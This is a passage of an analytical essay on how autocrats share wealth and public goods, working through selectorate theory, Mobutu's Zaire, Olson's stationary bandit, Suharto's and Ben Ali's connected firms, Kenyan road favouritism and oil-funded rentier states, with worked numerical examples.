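A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, compares 119 districts after the 2005 presidential election. The ruling party won the most votes in every district, and to do so it needed only one more vote than the runner-up received. The paper therefore uses the runner-up's vote count to measure the size of the winning coalition in each district.

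Seven of the eight outcomes, all but education spending, moved as the theory predicted. Where the runner-up's vote was twice as large, the share of homes with electricity was about 33% higher and infant mortality about 5% lower, after adjusting for poverty, population and farm output. Among districts that received vouchers for maize seed, which the paper counts as a private good, the vouchers were worth about 20% less. These percentages are calculated from the paper's coefficients. The paper reports larger ones because it uses an approximation meant for small changes, and a doubling is a large change.

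These results are weaker support for the theory than the score of seven out of eight suggests. The data cover a single election, so they can't show whether the votes or the services came first. Opposition parties may also be stronger in towns, which already have more electricity and clinics. The runner-up's vote also measures how close the contest was, and any party might work harder for voters it could lose. The paper counts spending on roads as a private good because construction offers chances for corruption, but roads are a standard example of a public good, and counting them as one would have made the result contradict the theory.

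The theory's basic assumptions also do not guarantee that a larger coalition will get more public goods. The water example had a clear switching point because supporters regarded cash and water as interchangeable. But people usually value an extra dollar more when they have less money, so as a coalition grows and each member's payment shrinks, the members may want cash more urgently.

Suppose the ruler spends *C* on cash for *W* supporters and *G* on public goods, with *C* + *G* = $100 million. Each supporter's satisfaction is ln(*C*/*W*) + ln(*G*), a common way to represent each extra dollar mattering less than the last. Since ln(*C*/*W*) = ln(*C*) − ln(*W*), adding supporters lowers each one's satisfaction but doesn't change the best way to split the money. The ruler should spend $50 million on public goods whether he has 1,000 supporters or a million. If the value of extra cash falls even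 faster as people get richer, a ruler with more supporters will spend less on public goods. The public could still gain if having more supporters forced the ruler to spend money he would otherwise have kept, but this depends on how hard it is for him to keep them loyal.

### Colonial rule and racism

Leopold had a smaller coalition in the Congo than in Belgium, but he was also a foreigner there, ruling Africans whom many Europeans of his time considered inferior. Any of these differences could explain why he treated the Congolese so much worse, and two countries are too few to separate their effects. The form of government in each country also wasn't decided by chance, since Leopold inherited Belgium's constitution but acquired the Congo to profit from it and designed its government himself.

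Bueno de Mesquita tries to set aside racism as an explanation by pointing to Mobutu, a Congolese ruler who later looted the same territory with a small coalition. This is good evidence that a ruler can behave this way without racism towards his subjects, but it doesn't show that racism made no difference under Leopold, since two rulers can do similar things for different reasons. Mobutu also took over a country that decades of colonial rule had shaped.

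The Belgian government that took over the Congo in 1908 depended on far more people than Leopold had there, so if a large coalition were enough to protect the population, the violence should have fallen sharply. King Albert I claimed in 1910 that Belgium no longer colonised as it had in the past, but Morel said the transfer had brought "no change whatsoever". Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber* examines three incidents in one forested district between 1908 and 1914, and finds that companies were still using violence and that the army put down resistance ruthlessly. Bueno de Mesquita nevertheless considers Belgian rule a significant improvement on Leopold's.

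Selectorate theory can explain why a larger coalition did not end the violence. The government's voters lived in Belgium, and a clinic in the Congo was no use to them. The Congolese were not part of the selectorate, so no Belgian politician needed their support, however many Belgians he had to please. But this also means that coalition size can't predict how a government will treat people it rules who have no chance of joining the coalition.

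## Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu Sese Seko, the commander of the Congolese army, seized power in November 1965, five years after the Congo became independent from Belgium. He renamed the country Zaire and ruled it until rebels drove him out in May 1997. By then income per person had fallen by about two thirds, and Mobutu and his associates had probably taken billions of dollars. Economists have offered several explanations of why Mobutu didn't look after the economy he lived off, as a selfish ruler who stays for 32 years might be expected to.

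### How Mobutu ruled

At the start of 1967, Mobutu nationalised the Belgian company that mined the country's copper. In November 1973 he announced that Zairians would take over plantations, farms and shops belonging to foreigners. Many of the best went to politicians, officials and his relatives. Few of the new owners knew how to run the businesses, and some sold the stock and closed down. Shortages followed, and within three years Mobutu was inviting some of the foreign owners back.

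Mobutu and his family also took money directly. According to *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use in 1977. Rupert and Ottaway (1997), in *Mobutu's fall from riches to rags*, cite an estimate in World Bank documents that Mobutu skimmed between $150 million and $400 million a year from copper and cobalt exports in the 1980s. Erwin Blumenthal of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 1982 that the president's office did not separate state spending from Mobutu's own.

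No official could feel safe in his post. Mobutu replaced them at will and jailed some for corruption, though much of his government was corrupt. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister until 1977, when a court sentenced him to death for treason. Mobutu spared him, later reappointed him foreign minister, and made him prime minister in 1980. Nguza fled abroad the next year and denounced Mobutu before the US Congress. He returned in 1985, became ambassador in Washington, and was prime minister again in 1991.

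Rupert and Ottaway reported that by April 1997 Zaire's roads, railways, ports and telephone networks were falling apart and largely unusable. Officials at every level stole public funds and demanded bribes, and neither the government nor foreign companies were investing. Inflation had at one point reached 7,000% a year, enough to raise prices 71-fold in twelve months.

### How much he took

Nobody knows how rich Mobutu became. The Seattle Times' *Mobutu's Wealth Drains Zaire* (1997) gave a range of $4 billion to $15 billion. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle*, US Treasury and IMF officials thought his fortune had peaked at $4 billion in the mid-1980s. Mobutu claimed in 1993 that he had no more than $10 million in available funds, but the Los Angeles Times (1997) notes that this did not include his foreign property.

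After Mobutu's fall, the new government's justice minister alleged that he had hidden $7.7 billion. CNN's *Swiss banks find only $3.4 million in Mobutu assets* (1997) reported the banks' finding. A Swiss banking regulator said Mobutu had probably spent the money, while Jean Ziegler, a member of the Swiss parliament, accused the banks of lying to protect their client. Switzerland kept the money it had found frozen for twelve years, then unfroze it in 2009. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland is forced to unfreeze Mobutu assets* (2009) attributed this to a lack of support from the Congolese authorities and the inflexibility of Mobutu's heirs.

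The best evidence that Mobutu had a large fortune is a set of partial bank records that US officials saw in 1981. A former US ambassador told Rupert and Ottaway that the records showed about $1 billion in liquid assets in Europe. Mobutu could have had that much in 1981 and little cash by 1997, because he gave a great deal away to relatives, friends and political clients. Skimming $150 million to $400 million a year from copper and cobalt alone would have brought in $1.5 billion to $4 billion over ten years. The money left in his accounts at the end is therefore a poor measure of how much he and his inner circle took.

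*Congo's Odious Debt* (Ndikumana and Boyce, 1998) estimates that $12 billion of capital had left Zaire by 1990, or nearly $18 billion with interest. The state's foreign debt reached about $14 billion under Mobutu, and the population was left owing it no matter who held the capital. Some of that capital surely belonged to merchants and companies trying to protect their savings, so the $12 billion isn't an estimate of theft.

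### The fall in incomes

*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* states that average income halved under Mobutu, but its chart shows a larger fall. The chart plots the natural logarithm of income, which drops from about 6.5 to about 5.5. A drop of one unit multiplies income by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so income fell by about 63%.

World Bank figures confirm the larger number. According to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, income per person after inflation fell 67%, from $1,278 in 1965 to $425 in 1997. It rose 11% up to 1974, fell 35% over the next fifteen years, and fell another 54% between 1989 and 1997.

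Mobutu clearly fails the before-and-after test, though perhaps not as badly as these figures suggest. Official statistics miss smuggling and other unrecorded trade, which people turn to when the legal economy stops working.

It is harder to say how well another government would have done. The price of copper fell sharply in 1975, which would have hurt any government of Zaire. Bad luck explains less of the later collapse. Zaire's copper earnings dropped from $1.4 billion in 1988 to $218 million in 1994, which Rupert and Ottaway blame on a collapse in world prices. But copper was only about a tenth cheaper in 1994 than in 1988, so most of the drop must have come from lower production. *Sources of Growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a 2004 IMF working paper by Cinyabuguma and Akitoby, likewise finds that poor policies and bad governance contributed to the country's decline.

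Mobutu's peacetime rule did far more damage to incomes than the fighting that came before it. Income per person fell by only 2% between 1960 and 1965, despite rebellions and secessions. Mobutu's defenders could argue that the alternative to his rule was civil war, and incomes did keep falling during the two wars after he left, to $322 per person in 2002.

### The stationary bandit

The best-known argument that a settled ruler should do better than this comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wanted to explain why most people living under Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, even though he taxed them heavily. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary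 bandit plans to steal from the same people again next year, so he does better to take only part of what they have and to keep other thieves away.

Suppose that people produce 100 when there is no tax and less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times output:

revenue = 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for the people |
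|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 50%, so even a completely selfish ruler would stop there, and his subjects would be much better off than at 90%. But output has halved by that point, and a ruler who cared about the people would have stopped much earlier.

The same reasoning applies to public goods. If the ruler takes half of all output, a road that costs 10 and adds 30 to output brings him 15, so he builds it. A road that costs 10 and adds 15 brings him only 7.5. He leaves that one unbuilt, although it would have made the country richer. In general he keeps spending until

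t × (output added by the last unit of spending) = 1.

A ruler who takes half of output therefore recovers his spending on public goods only if each unit spent adds at least two units of output, while one who takes a tenth needs it to add at least ten. Olson calls a ruler's stake in the whole economy an encompassing interest, and the larger it is, the more public goods he profits from providing.

Olson still thought democracy was better than autocracy. A ruling majority can also tax everyone for its own benefit, but its members earn wages and profits, which fall when taxes discourage work. In the example above, a majority that earned 60% of all income would have 60 if it took no tax for itself. At a rate of 50%, it would collect 25 in tax and keep 15 of its earnings, for a total of 40. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority with a large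 enough share of income takes nothing for itself.

### Why 32 years in power were not enough

Olson argues that a ruler's plans depend on how long he expects to last. Suppose a shop is worth $100,000 and pays $8,000 a year in tax, and ignore interest. A ruler who is sure of 32 more years will leave the shop alone, because the taxes will come to $256,000. If he has a one in ten chance of losing power each year, he can expect to collect for only about ten years, or $80,000 in total, so he does better to seize the shop. About 3% of rulers who faced those odds would still be in office 32 years later. Mobutu's 32 years in power therefore don't show that he ever expected to rule for long.

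This explanation fits the 1990s fairly well. Soldiers mutinied in 1991 and 1993, Western governments withdrew their support, and Mobutu's government printed money at a ruinous rate, as Olson expects of a ruler with little time left. But the economic collapse also made Mobutu less secure, so the collapse and his insecurity may have worsened each other. The explanation fits 1973 badly, because incomes were rising, copper was expensive and Mobutu had no serious rival when he gave away the foreigners' businesses.

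Mobutu may also have feared that roads and schools would help his opponents. Roads carry rebels as well as crops, and educated people can organise. In the example above, the better road earned the ruler 15 and cost him 10. If it also raised his chance of being overthrown by one percentage point, and staying in power was worth 1,000 to him, the added risk would be an expected loss of another 10, and he would not build it. A ruler who steals more has more to lose from being overthrown, so he has more reason to leave the country without roads.

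James Robinson, the economist who objected that rulers with large stakes in their economies had still ruined them, has repeated a story suggesting that Mobutu neglected roads to protect himself from rebels. When rebels were attacking the president of Rwanda, Mobutu supposedly told him that Mobutu had never built a road, and that the rebels were now using Rwanda's roads to reach its president. The story may not be true, and there is little other evidence that Mobutu let the roads decay on purpose. Railways and ports decayed too, although Zaire's mines needed them. The bad roads also did not save Mobutu, since the rebels who started in the east in October 1996 reached the capital, on the other side of the country, in about seven months.

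### Divide and rule

Mobutu's treatment of Nguza suggests a different explanation, which Daron Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier set out in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004). In their model, people could remove a thieving ruler if they acted together, but he can break up any alliance by punishing whoever proposes it and paying off those asked to join.

In a simplified example, two regions, North and South, each produce 100 a year, and the ruler takes half. Without him, each region would keep 80, and the rest would pay for an ordinary government. The regions can remove him only if they act together. If the North proposes this, the ruler can give the South both regions' output for one year, 200 in total, and then go back to taking half.

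| How far ahead the South looks | What it gets by staying loyal | What it gets by joining the North |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 350 | 320 |
| 10 years | 650 | 800 |

If the South looks four years ahead, it will take the bribe. The North can foresee this and would lose a year's income by speaking up, so it keeps quiet. The South keeps quiet for the same reason. The ruler goes on robbing both and never has to pay the bribe.

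If the South looks ten years ahead, it will join the North unless the ruler can add at least 150 to his offer. He can't get this from the two regions, because he is already offering everything they produce, but he could get it from foreign aid or a copper mine. The model therefore predicts that rulers like Mobutu will last longer where they have income from outside the productive economy and where their opponents are short-sighted.

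Mobutu did keep his rivals divided by jailing them, pardoning them and giving them back their jobs. But he also handed out money all the time, whereas in the model the threat of a bribe is enough. His gifts look more like payments to a winning coalition in selectorate theory. One diplomat whom Rupert and Ottaway interviewed thought Mobutu had to give money away to keep his position.

### Aid, copper and other thieves

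The evidence is strongest for outside income. According to UPI (1997), Zaire received more than $3.9 billion in international aid between 1982 and 1991, despite the IMF's warnings about corruption. Western governments wanted an anti-communist ally in central Africa. According to an article in Third World Resurgence, Mobutu visited Washington some years after those warnings, when Zaire could no longer make its loan payments, and obtained $187 million from the IMF and $87 million from the World Bank.

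Aid and copper income gave Mobutu less reason to care how much everyone else produced. If he took half of the income from copper but only 2% of what farmers produced, a farm road would have to add 50 units of output for every unit he spent on it just for him to break even. This fits the weak form of the claim, that rulers benefit people only when they need those people. The timing of his fall also fits. He lost most of his copper earnings and Western aid in the early 1990s, and by 1997 he was struggling to pay for the upkeep of his own plane. But the rebels also had foreign backing, so it is hard to say how much the loss of money contributed to his fall.

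Mobutu's income from copper doesn't explain why he let the copper industry collapse. He had a larger stake in the mines than in anything else in Zaire, so he should have wanted to maintain them even if he had no interest in farmers. A likely reason is that he lacked the monopoly on theft that Olson assumes a stationary bandit has, because officials at every level were also taking a share.

This can do great damage even if every thief is as calculating as Olson's bandit. Suppose that *n* people can each tax the same output of 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is now the sum of their rates. If each sets his rate to collect as much as he can, taking the others' rates as fixed, each will choose a rate of 1/(*n* + 1).

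| Number of thieves | Combined rate | Output | Total stolen | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 91% | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Each thief ignores how his theft reduces what the others can take, so together they steal too much even for their own good. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) makes the same point about competing warlords, who would do better to merge into a single autocracy.

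Mobutu could have tried to stop his officials and soldiers from stealing too, but he would have had to pay them instead. Letting them live off bribes was a cheap way to reward them, at least for a while. But it won him little loyalty in the end. When the rebels came, The Christian Science Monitor noted, his unpaid army did not defend him.

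## What families, associates and home regions receive: Indonesia, Tunisia and Kenya

The evidence of what a ruler's family and associates receive is better for three other autocracies than for Mobutu's Zaire. Economists used share prices in Indonesia, the tax records of confiscated firms in Tunisia, and road budgets and old maps in Kenya.

### Rumours about Suharto's health

General Suharto ruled Indonesia from 1967 to 1998. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a study of Indonesian manufacturing, cites estimates that his family amassed between $15 billion and $35 billion in those years. His children and several of his old allies owned large business groups. Their wealth alone doesn't show how much they gained from their ties to Suharto, since some may have been good at business. Their firms' profits are also a poor measure of this, because a firm may have to spend what it gains from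 its connections on maintaining them.

Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used the stock market instead. If a firm's value depends on the president, its shares should fall further than other shares when investors think he may be dying. Six rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta exchange between 1995 and 1997. The Castle Group, a Jakarta consulting firm, had already rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups belonging to Suharto's children and to allies such as Liem Sioe Liong and Bob Hasan got a 5. Together the 25 groups had 79 firms on the exchange.

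The more dependent firms did worse in all six episodes. In the most severe one, in July 1996, returns were about 0.95 percentage points lower for each extra point on the scale, so a firm rated 5 did nearly 4 percentage points worse than a firm rated 1.

These falls understate what the connections were worth, because a rumour only made Suharto's departure more likely. To estimate the full value, Fisman measured how the gap between firms widened when the whole market fell further. His result was roughly

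effect of each point of dependence = −0.19 + 0.28 × market return,

with both returns in per cent and the market return adjusted for movements elsewhere in Asia. He then asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto suddenly died, and the most common answer was 20%. The formula gives −0.19 + 0.28 × (−20), or about −5.8 points for each step on the scale. The four steps between the least and the most dependent firms come to about 23 percentage points.

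The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The predicted gap is about six times larger than any Fisman observed and relies on the bankers' guess, and the ratings were the consultants' opinions. But connected firms did no worse than others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after sharp falls in American shares, so they were not simply more sensitive to all bad news.

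Fisman found no systematic link between dependence on Suharto and share prices when Suharto actually fell in May 1998. But that result is hard to interpret, because the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were changing hands, and Suharto's successor was his longtime associate B. J. Habibie.

Share prices measure what connections are worth to a firm's owners, which can differ from what everyone else loses. Some favours, such as a lower tax bill, simply transfer money from the state to the firm. The firms rated 5 paid about 15% of their pre-tax income in tax, compared with an average of 21%, although with only 14 such firms the difference could be chance. A monopoly can cost its customers more than it earns its owner, because some people stop buying at the higher price.

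### What other Indonesians gained

Life improved for most Indonesians during the same three decades. Average income rose several times over, the government built primary schools across the countryside, and the poverty rate fell steeply. The financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 then reversed some of these gains.

A family can get very rich while this happens. If Suharto's family took $35 billion over 31 years, it took about $1.1 billion a year, which would have been roughly 0.6% of Indonesia's 1995 national income of about $200 billion. An economy that grows by 5% a year adds that much in about six weeks. This comparison understates the harm to the economy, because the economy was much smaller in Suharto's early years, and because it leaves out both his associates' gains and the damage done by monopolies and bad investments. Many people blamed the crisis itself on investors who had backed political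 connections over productive businesses, but Fisman's study was not designed to test that claim.

Indonesia is still a serious problem for the strong form of the claim, under which almost nobody outside the inner circle should benefit. Tens of millions of people with no link to Suharto became better off, though they might have done as well under another government, since several of Indonesia's neighbours also grew fast. The weak form is harder to judge. Suharto may have spent money on villages to prevent another revolt. He came to power after the army had killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists, whose party had drawn much of its support from poor villagers. But a defender of the weak form can always find a need like this afterwards.

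### Ben Ali's family firms

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until an uprising drove him out in January 2011. The new government confiscated the property of Ben Ali and 113 of his relatives and in-laws, including about 400 businesses, 550 properties, 367 bank accounts and 48 boats and yachts. The officials in charge valued everything at about $13 billion, more than a quarter of the country's yearly output.

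In *All in the Family*, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2014) found 220 of the confiscated firms in Tunisia's business register and matched them to tax records. The firms produced about 3% of private output but received 21% of net private profits. They provided less than 1% of jobs, according to the World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014), and earned $233 million in 2010.

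The family's share of the profits made by profitable firms could have been well below 21%, because the 21% is a share of net profits, which subtract the losses of failing firms. If some firms earn $300 million and the rest lose $200 million, net profits are $100 million. A family that earns $21 million then has 21% of net profits, but only 7% of what the profitable firms made. Such losses are one likely reason the Tunisian total was so low. If $233 million was 21% of all net private profits, the total was only $1.1 billion, or roughly 2.5% of GDP, which is very little for a country's whole private sector. Figures on profits and turnover were also missing for about a third of firms, mostly exporters. The family's firms were still clearly far more profitable for their size than others, and Rijkers and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on the importance of connections, because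 they counted only firms that the family owned, not those of its friends.

The recorded profits also do not account for the family's fortune. At $233 million a year, the firms would have needed 56 years to earn $13 billion, and Ben Ali ruled for 23. The firms may have hidden some of their profits, the family may have made most of its money in other ways, or the officials may have overvalued what they seized.

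### How the rules protected them

Tunisia's 1993 investment code set out which industries firms needed government permission to enter and which were restricted for foreign investors. Ben Ali could change the code by decree, and 22 decrees amended its main provisions. His family's firms dominated telecommunications and air transport and were prominent in property, all industries that were hard to enter.

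Such a rule can make its beneficiary rich without costing the treasury anything. Suppose a million people buy phone service that costs $10 a month to provide, and competition would push the price down to about $11. If the president refuses permission to all of his son-in-law's rivals, the son-in-law can charge $15 and collect up to $4 million a month more from his customers than he could with competition.

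The data fit this account. Rijkers and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, a typical family firm's market share was 6.3 percentage points above the average firm's. The whole difference came from the regulated industries. New restrictions were more likely in industries where the family already had firms, and they tended to coincide with the launch of new family firms.

It is harder to show that Ben Ali wrote the rules to benefit his relatives, who may have picked industries that were already profitable and protected. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora accept in the journal version of *All in the family* (2017) that this explains part of the pattern. There were also few changes to the code to study. But the timing of the new restrictions is suspicious, and Ben Ali signed the decrees himself.

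The family may also have evaded tariffs. Rijkers and Baghdadi found in *Political Connections and Tariff Evasion* that when the state sold firms to Ben Ali's relatives, the prices those firms reported for their imports fell. Sales to other buyers had no such effect. If the tariff is 20%, an importer who declares a $1,000 machine at $500 saves $100. The relatives' firms could also have started buying cheaper goods, but it would be odd if only they did.

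Foreign observers mostly admired Tunisia at the time. Its economy grew by 4% to 5% a year, the World Economic Forum repeatedly ranked it the most competitive in Africa, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank held it up as a model. Part of the explanation is that the investment code favored exporters. Firms that sold at least 70% of their output abroad paid no tax on profits or turnover, which attracted foreign investors, while much of the home market stayed closed to competition. A foreign manufacturer could therefore do well in Tunisia without competing with the president's relatives. Tunisians had to buy from the protected firms, and many Tunisians could not find work.

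### Kenya's roads

In Kenya, favours also went to whole districts. British officials had drawn the colony's district borders so that a single ethnic group was the majority in 38 of the 41 districts. Kenya's first three presidents were Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu; Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin; and Mwai Kibaki, a Kikuyu. Kenya banned opposition parties in 1969 and allowed them again in 1992, so Kenyatta and Moi each governed both with and without legal opposition.

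Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, used these changes to study where governments built roads between 1963 and 2011. Roads were the largest item in the development budget, and the president's office controlled them closely. The paper gives each district a score for each year:

score = district's share of road spending / district's share of population.

A district with 2% of the people and 6% of the spending scores 3. If spending per person were equal, every district would score 1. The table shows how much higher or lower the score was in districts of the president's group than in districts where neither Kikuyu nor Kalenjin were a majority.

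| Years | President | Opposition parties | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | Kenyatta (Kikuyu) | Legal | −0.44 |
| 1970–1978 | Kenyatta (Kikuyu) | Banned | +0.96 |
| 1979–1992 | Moi (Kalenjin) | Banned | +1.88 |
| 1993–2002 | Moi (Kalenjin) | Legal | +0.70 |
| 2003–2011 | Kibaki (Kikuyu) | Legal | 0.00 |

Only the two differences from the years of the ban are statistically significant. When Moi replaced Kenyatta, the average score of Kalenjin districts rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3, while that of Kikuyu districts fell. Districts of other groups, where about 70% of Kenyans lived, got less than the national average in all 23 years without legal opposition.

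Kikuyu and Kalenjin districts might have received more roads because they were better places to build them. To check this, Burgess and colleagues simulated a network that had the same total length of paved road as Kenya built and connected large towns close to each other first. The simulated roads did not favour the president's districts. Michelin road maps, made independently of the government, confirm that the real roads did. Based on these maps, the president's districts got about five times the average length of new paved road per person under autocracy.

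Burgess and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the favouritism disappeared under democracy. Their preferred estimate, which combines all the years, puts the president's districts 1.72 above other districts under autocracy and 1.72 − 1.32 = 0.40 above them under multiparty rule. If there had been no bias, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 0.40 about a third of the time. The data are consistent with no favouritism, but also with a fair amount of it. For paved roads, the same method gives a larger gap under multiparty rule, 1.88, which is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A safer conclusion is that favouritism fell sharply when opposition became legal, and that in road spending it had vanished by Kibaki's time.

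### What restrained the presidents

Multiparty elections could have changed road building because Moi now needed votes from more groups. If rulers reward whoever keeps them in power, closely contested districts should then have received more roads, but Burgess and colleagues found no sign of this. They think scrutiny mattered more. A leading newspaper, the *Daily Nation*, printed about twice as many stories on roads after 1992 as before, and parliament and civic organisations gradually became more independent. These changes came too close together to tell which of them restrained the president.

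Moi's earlier behaviour fits the weak form of the claim better. After Kikuyu officers led a failed coup in 1982, he put Kalenjin loyalists in charge of the army and the police, and road spending shifted even further towards Kalenjin districts. He now depended more on his own group and gave it more. He may also have trusted and liked its members more by then, so the timing doesn't show why he did it.

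Nominal power-sharing did little for other groups. Even under autocracy, Kenyan cabinets included ministers from many of them, but a minister's home districts got no extra roads, even if he was the minister of public works. The only exception was the vice president, whose group's districts received about two and a half times the average under autocracy.

### Night lights in other countries

In *Regional Favoritism*, Hodler and Raschky (2014) looked for such favouritism across 126 countries, using satellite images of 38,427 regions from 1992 to 2009. A leader's birth region was about 4% brighter at night while he was in power than at other times, and by their estimate its output was about 1% higher. In countries with weak political institutions, the region was about 30% brighter and its output about 9% higher.

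The effect was also larger where people had less schooling, and foreign aid and oil income increased it in countries with weak institutions. It grew faster once a leader had been in power for about 12 years, by which time most democracies would have forced him out. Hodler and Raschky take this as support for enforcing term limits, though leaders who last that long are often autocrats who would favour their home regions anyway. *Regional Favoritism* (Düben, Hodler and Raschky, 2026) confirmed the main pattern with newer satellite data and many more countries, and again found a larger effect under undemocratic institutions.

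Democracy seems to do less to curb favouritism towards a leader's whole ethnic group. De Luca, Hodler and colleagues (2018) found in *Ethnic Favoritism* that the leader's ethnic homeland became 7% to 10% brighter at night in a sample of about 140 countries. The effect was no smaller outside Africa or in richer countries, and it existed in democracies too. Elections may encourage it, since a politician can win votes by promising to look after his own group.

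This result seems to conflict with the one from Kenya, but that may be because roads are only one kind of favour, and a very visible one. A president whom journalists are watching could switch to jobs or contracts, whose effects would also show up in night lights. Kenyan cabinet posts offer some support for this explanation. The president's group held about 65% more of them than its population would suggest, and that did not change when opposition parties returned.

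### Whether ordinary people in a favoured region gain

The favoured circle was much wider in Kenya than in the other two countries. In Tunisia it was a family of about a hundred people, whose firms employed few others. In Indonesia it included Suharto's family and the owners of the best-connected business groups, while ordinary Indonesians gained more from general growth, schools and public spending than from any link to Suharto. In Kenya under Moi, it included the districts where most of the Kalenjin, about a tenth of the population, lived. Paved roads there benefited farmers and bus passengers as well as the president's friends.

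Extra light or road spending could still benefit mainly an elite. Mobutu built himself a $100 million palace complex in his remote home town, Gbadolite, with an airport that could take Concorde, all of which would have been visible from space. But the town also got the best water, electricity and medical services in Zaire, and Hodler and Raschky find that a considerable part of the benefits of favouritism usually spreads over fairly large areas.

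*Favoritism and Firms* (Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from surveys of businesses. It found that firms near a leader's birthplace had 14% higher sales and 8% more employees while he was in office, or about six extra jobs at an average firm. They also paid higher wages, so at least some workers gained along with the owners. But the surveys leave out farms, unregistered businesses and firms with fewer than five workers, where many of the poorest people work. The estimates also come from countries where the leader changed during the study, which excludes many of the longest-ruling autocrats.

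Research on health and schooling suggests the gains can reach poor families too. Burgess and colleagues cite a study of 18 African countries in which children from the leader's ethnic group were less likely to die in infancy and more likely to finish primary school.

These benefits often don't last, and other regions help pay for them. Asatryan and colleagues found that firms' extra sales came from government spending on local goods and services and faded almost as soon as the leader left office. The firms did not export more or improve their management. De Luca and colleagues found that ethnic homelands returned to their normal brightness within two years. But in *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited*, Bora (2025) used more frequent and more accurate satellite images, from 2012 to 2025, and found that the extra light appears immediately and lingers after the leader has gone.

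Even a favoured group may be worse off than it would be under an honest government. In the model that Burgess and colleagues use, the president cares only about how much he can take. Suppose he taxes everyone $100 and provides services worth $60 to each member of his own group and $20 to everyone else. His own people lose $40 each. They would be better off with a government that taxed them $50 for services worth $70. But if they abandon him, the next president may come from the other group, and then they would lose $80. They therefore support a president who takes more from them than he gives back, and he can keep raising taxes until they are almost willing to risk replacing him. The Kenyan data can't show how close Moi came to that point, because they record the roads that Kalenjin districts received but not what he and his associates took from their residents.

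## Oil wealth in Equatorial Guinea, the Gulf and Norway

Kenya's presidents could favour their own districts only with money from taxpayers, lenders or foreign donors. A ruler whose country exports a lot of oil can also spend what foreigners pay for it. A few thousand workers can produce the oil, and most of the price is rent, meaning income beyond what production costs. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on such payments from abroad a rentier state. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. A rentier state's income hardly depends on its people's work, and the same might one day be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies.

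### What oil income changes

Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. Suppose two governments each have revenue of $1 billion. One gets 90% of it from taxes and the other gets 10%, with oil supplying the rest. If a third of taxpayers refuse to pay, the first government loses $300 million and has to offer them something, while the second loses about $33 million and can ignore them. Scholars of the Middle East summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

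*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that gives some support for this step. A treatment about taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while a treatment about windfall income did not. But monitoring a village official falls far short of demanding elections. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury's objection that heavy taxes in the Middle East have provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

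A ruler can also use oil money to reward supporters with jobs and contracts, buy off groups that might have organised against him, and pay for police and weapons to use against everyone else. In the Republic of Congo, the government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard.

An oil-rich ruler does not necessarily gain less from schools and health than a ruler without oil. If a school adds $400 a year to what its pupils later produce, and the ruler takes a quarter of that in tax, he gains $100 a year whether or not he also owns an oil field. If the school was worth building before the oil, it still is, and he can now afford it more easily.

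Oil alone doesn't make a ruler neglect schools; something else has to change too. He may cut taxes to keep people quiet and then, like Mobutu when he lived off copper and aid, have less reason to care how much they produce. The oil industry employs few people, so schooling may add less to output than it would in a country of factories. Oil also gives him more to lose if educated people organise against him, as Mobutu may have feared. Or he may stop bothering about small sums. A ruler with plenty of oil can still treat people generously, if he wants to or is afraid of them. The rentier argument predicts that people will have little control over him, but it doesn't predict how well they will live.

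### Equatorial Guinea

Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa, since he overthrew his uncle in 1979. Mobil found a large oil field offshore in 1995. Ten years later the country was pumping about 375,000 barrels a day and had fewer than a million people. At $50 a barrel, that was roughly $7,000 worth of oil per person each year. GDP per person rose from a few hundred dollars in the mid-1990s to about $20,000 in 2008. It has since fallen to just under $7,000, because the fields are running down.

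Equatorial Guinea's GDP overstates what residents could have received, since it includes profits that foreign oil companies took out of the country. Even so, the oil money did little for most people. In 2006, near the peak of production, 77% of the population lived below the national poverty line, according to a household survey. Writers still quote that figure because the government has released few surveys since.

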